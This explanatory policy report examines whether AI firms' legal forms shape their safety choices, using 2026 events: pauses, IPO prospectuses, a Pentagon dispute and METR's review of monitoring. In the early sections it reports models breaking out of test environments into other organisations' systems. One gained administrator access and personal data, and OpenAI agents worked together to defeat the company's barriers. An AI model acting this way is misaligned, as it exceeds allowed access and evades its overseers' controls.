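No published document shows that anyone kept the tests running to save money. The nearest thing to evidence of commercial pressure is in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team behind its safety framework. The company described the move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. But the team still existed in May and June, when staff missed the most useful warnings, so its closure cannot explain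 why they missed them.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

About two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the public knew that models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first reported three such models, then four in the prospectus for its share sale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, writes that one of them gained administrator access and saw an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

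Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three. Anthropic's and Meta's models escaped because an outside supplier had set up test environments wrongly. At OpenAI, many agents worked together to defeat the company's own barriers, and the behaviour also affected the training of a model still in development. OpenAI was also the only company that noticed the problem early and failed to fix it.

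OpenAI had the worst incident, even though its directors have the strictest legal duty on safety. If legal form mattered most, the worst incident should have been at Meta, which is an ordinary corporation. But incidents from a single summer are a poor basis for ranking the legal forms. OpenAI may have been testing more capable models or running riskier tests, and a company that looks harder for such incidents will find more of them. The three cases show only that neither a public benefit charter nor a mission-only rule was enough to prevent such an incident.

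### Pauses, safety cases and a later flotation

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, gives two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

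OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for such a model before one existed, but OpenAI had not yet written them. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising. By 10 September, OpenAI had announced a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on Astra.

In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to document safety before continuing such training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases, cut its most advanced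 training off from the live internet, and begun to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

OpenAI also delayed its IPO. Altman said in September that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". This was his first on-the-record confirmation that the IPO would not happen in 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

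The pauses are documented and took up time in a close race, and OpenAI says they put it at a competitive disadvantage. They count against the view that money decides everything, but a board that cared only about profit might have paused too. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, other states had told it to preserve documents, and a second break-in could have driven away business customers. Similarly, few companies would choose to sell shares just after such an incident, when investors might pay less for them.

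The September pause may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Chips not used for training can serve paying customers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this influenced the decision. Still, the episode resembles Boeing's reforms after its crashes, which also served the company's interests once the damage was visible.

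### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors. Anthropic's list, published in October 2026, ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), it also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

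Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Companies list a wide range of risks in prospectuses because warning investors makes a company harder to sue. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects to compromise on safety, but it does show that Anthropic considers the conflict between speed and safety real enough to disclose.

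Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other steps towards slowing the most advanced AI only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. This is one commentator's interpretation, although it agrees with the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to stop.

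Anthropic has promised a public benefit fund at least 5% of its stock, and the founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. These gifts don't require the company to give up any profit, and like the OpenAI nonprofit's shares, they become more valuable as the company grows. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy expert at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

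The prospectus also covers little of what the public would want to know. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors.

### A refusal that cost money

Anthropic has turned down business on principle at least once. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a risk to national security. A trial court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a month later an appeals court upheld the label. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation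 and drive customers away.

Anthropic's refusal is documented and was probably expensive, but legal form is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI, also a public benefit corporation, agreed to a contract with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order, and said the contract had its own limits on surveillance and weapons. Google, part of an ordinary corporation, had dropped a public pledge against building AI for weapons a year earlier. The two public benefit corporations made different decisions, as one would expect from a duty that lets directors decide how to balance competing interests. The refusal also concerned what a customer might do with a model, so it does not show whether Anthropic would hold back a profitable product because the product itself might cause an accident.

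### METR's review

Outsiders can seldom check a company's account of its own safety, but METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, did so in October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of what the models could do, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

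METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, Anthropic's safety will depend more and more on its safeguards as its models improve, and METR trusted those least. The review is strong evidence about the quality of one company's work, because METR saw material that others could not. It is not evidence of motive, since monitoring can be weak because a company is rushing or because nobody yet knows how to do it well. Anthropic deserves credit for letting critics see unflattering material and publish their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly describes a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate.

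### Limits that nobody will accept alone

In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down in coordination with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI's reason is that a company that holds back alone risks losing ground.

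OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score.

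Kaplan's objections are technical and may well be correct. They also show how hard even the first step is for two companies that both say they want limits, because a measure that looks neutral may favour whichever company relies less on the thing being measured.

A better legal duty does not remove the problem, as the earlier example of the $400 billion company shows. Without a rival, the delay cut the chance of a $5 trillion accident by half a percentage point, which was worth $25 billion to the public. Suppose instead that a less careful rival will release a similar product anyway, so that waiting alone cuts the chance by only 0.1 points, worth $5 billion. Suppose also that the company loses customers and influence to that rival, which adds 0.2 points to the risk, or $10 billion of expected harm. Waiting alone then makes the public $5 billion worse off, so even directors who ignored profit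 would vote for release. If both companies waited, the public would get the full $25 billion, and neither company would lose customers to the other.

The decision therefore depends on how careless the directors think the rival is, and every company has a reason to think badly of its competitors. Only an agreement or a law that binds both companies removes the dilemma. An agreement between competitors to hold back products may need careful drafting to comply with competition law.

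### Investors who asked for caution

Some investors have pushed for more caution. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and philanthropist, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Two years later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His example shows that an investor may care about more than returns, but he was a rich individual who had already funded AI safety research, not a fund that owed returns to pensioners.

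Stockholders of large listed companies have also voted on proposals about AI. At Microsoft in December 2023, about a fifth of the votes supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. At Apple two months later, more than a third supported a proposal from a trade union federation's investment fund for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. Both proposals failed, but the votes are evidence that a substantial minority of investors wanted more information. Neither proposal called for delaying a product or accepting lower profits, so the votes do not show how much profit investors would give up for safety.

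Such proposals are even less likely to pass at the companies that matter most here. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold a majority of the votes, and buyers of Anthropic's shares cannot outvote its founders. Investors who want caution therefore have to persuade the founders, just as anyone else would.

In *Coming Soon*, a summary of her November report, Lévesque (2026) expects going public to weaken companies' incentive to put mission above profit, but also to create new opportunities for shareholder activism and for holding companies to their word under securities law. If a listed company misleads investors about its safety practices, people who lost money on its shares can sue. They can get to court more easily than the public can, though they would be suing over their own losses.

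SAN describes the opposite pressure. If OpenAI released a more powerful model first, stock analysts might judge Anthropic too slow and too safe, even if its caution was right. SAN made this prediction months before Anthropic's listing. By early December, Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks, too short a time to test the prediction.

### Comparing companies with different legal forms

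Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. Lévesque compares their legal structures with their conduct and concludes that structure alone does not make them keep their promises, because it cannot withstand financial pressure. The changes to safety policies and the removal of OpenAI's profit cap support her conclusion.

Her stronger claim, that all three resolve any tension in favour of money, is harder to defend. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. Both decisions could be explained as protecting the companies' reputations and therefore their profits, but if every costly decision is explained that way, no evidence could prove the claim wrong.

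Independent ratings offer a broader comparison, but the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, includes company structure and mandate among its indicators. A company can therefore score better partly because of its legal form, so the overall grade is a poor test of whether that form improves safety.

In July 2025 the institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D. The top two grades went to companies with a mission in their structure. Something other than legal form must explain much of the difference, though, because Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation and Meta is one, yet their grades were as far apart as those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies also earn higher grades for publishing policies and test results, which may not reflect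 how safe their models are.

Five companies are too few to show what causes the differences in their safety decisions, because there are more possible explanations than companies to test them on. Anthropic differs from Meta in its legal form, but also in its founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety, in its customers, who are mostly businesses, and in having no advertising business to fund it. Founders also choose the legal form, and those who already care about safety are more likely to set up a trust, so their company might have been just as careful without one.

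OpenAI has had three legal structures, but their effects on safety decisions are hard to isolate because its technology, staff, revenue and rivals changed at the same time. The nonprofit that published research in 2016 faced different dangers from the company that sold agents to millions of people in 2026, whatever their directors' duties were.

### Records that would settle the question

The most useful data would be a log of every major release that each company keeps in the same format. It would record how many days of testing the safety staff asked for and how many they got, which warnings they raised, who decided to go ahead, and how much revenue the company expected to lose by waiting. Companies probably have most of this already in emails and meeting notes. SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but not the ordinary decisions that came before them.

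Researchers could use such a log to examine what happens after a competitor launches a new model, since a company does not control when its rivals launch. Suppose that after such launches, average testing time fell from 40 days to 30 at companies whose directors must put the mission first on safety, and from 40 to 20 at ordinary corporations. Both groups would have cut testing under pressure, but the first would have kept 10 more days of it. If both fell to 20, the duty would appear to make no difference to testing time. Researchers would still need to check that the days were equally useful and that the gap was not due to founders who care about safety.

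Anthropic's listing in November 2026 allows another comparison, because OpenAI does not expect to list until 2027. If Anthropic spent less time on testing after its listing and OpenAI did not over the same period, pressure from the stock market would be a likely cause. The logs would also have to cover the months before the listing, so someone would need to collect them before staff leave or forget the details.
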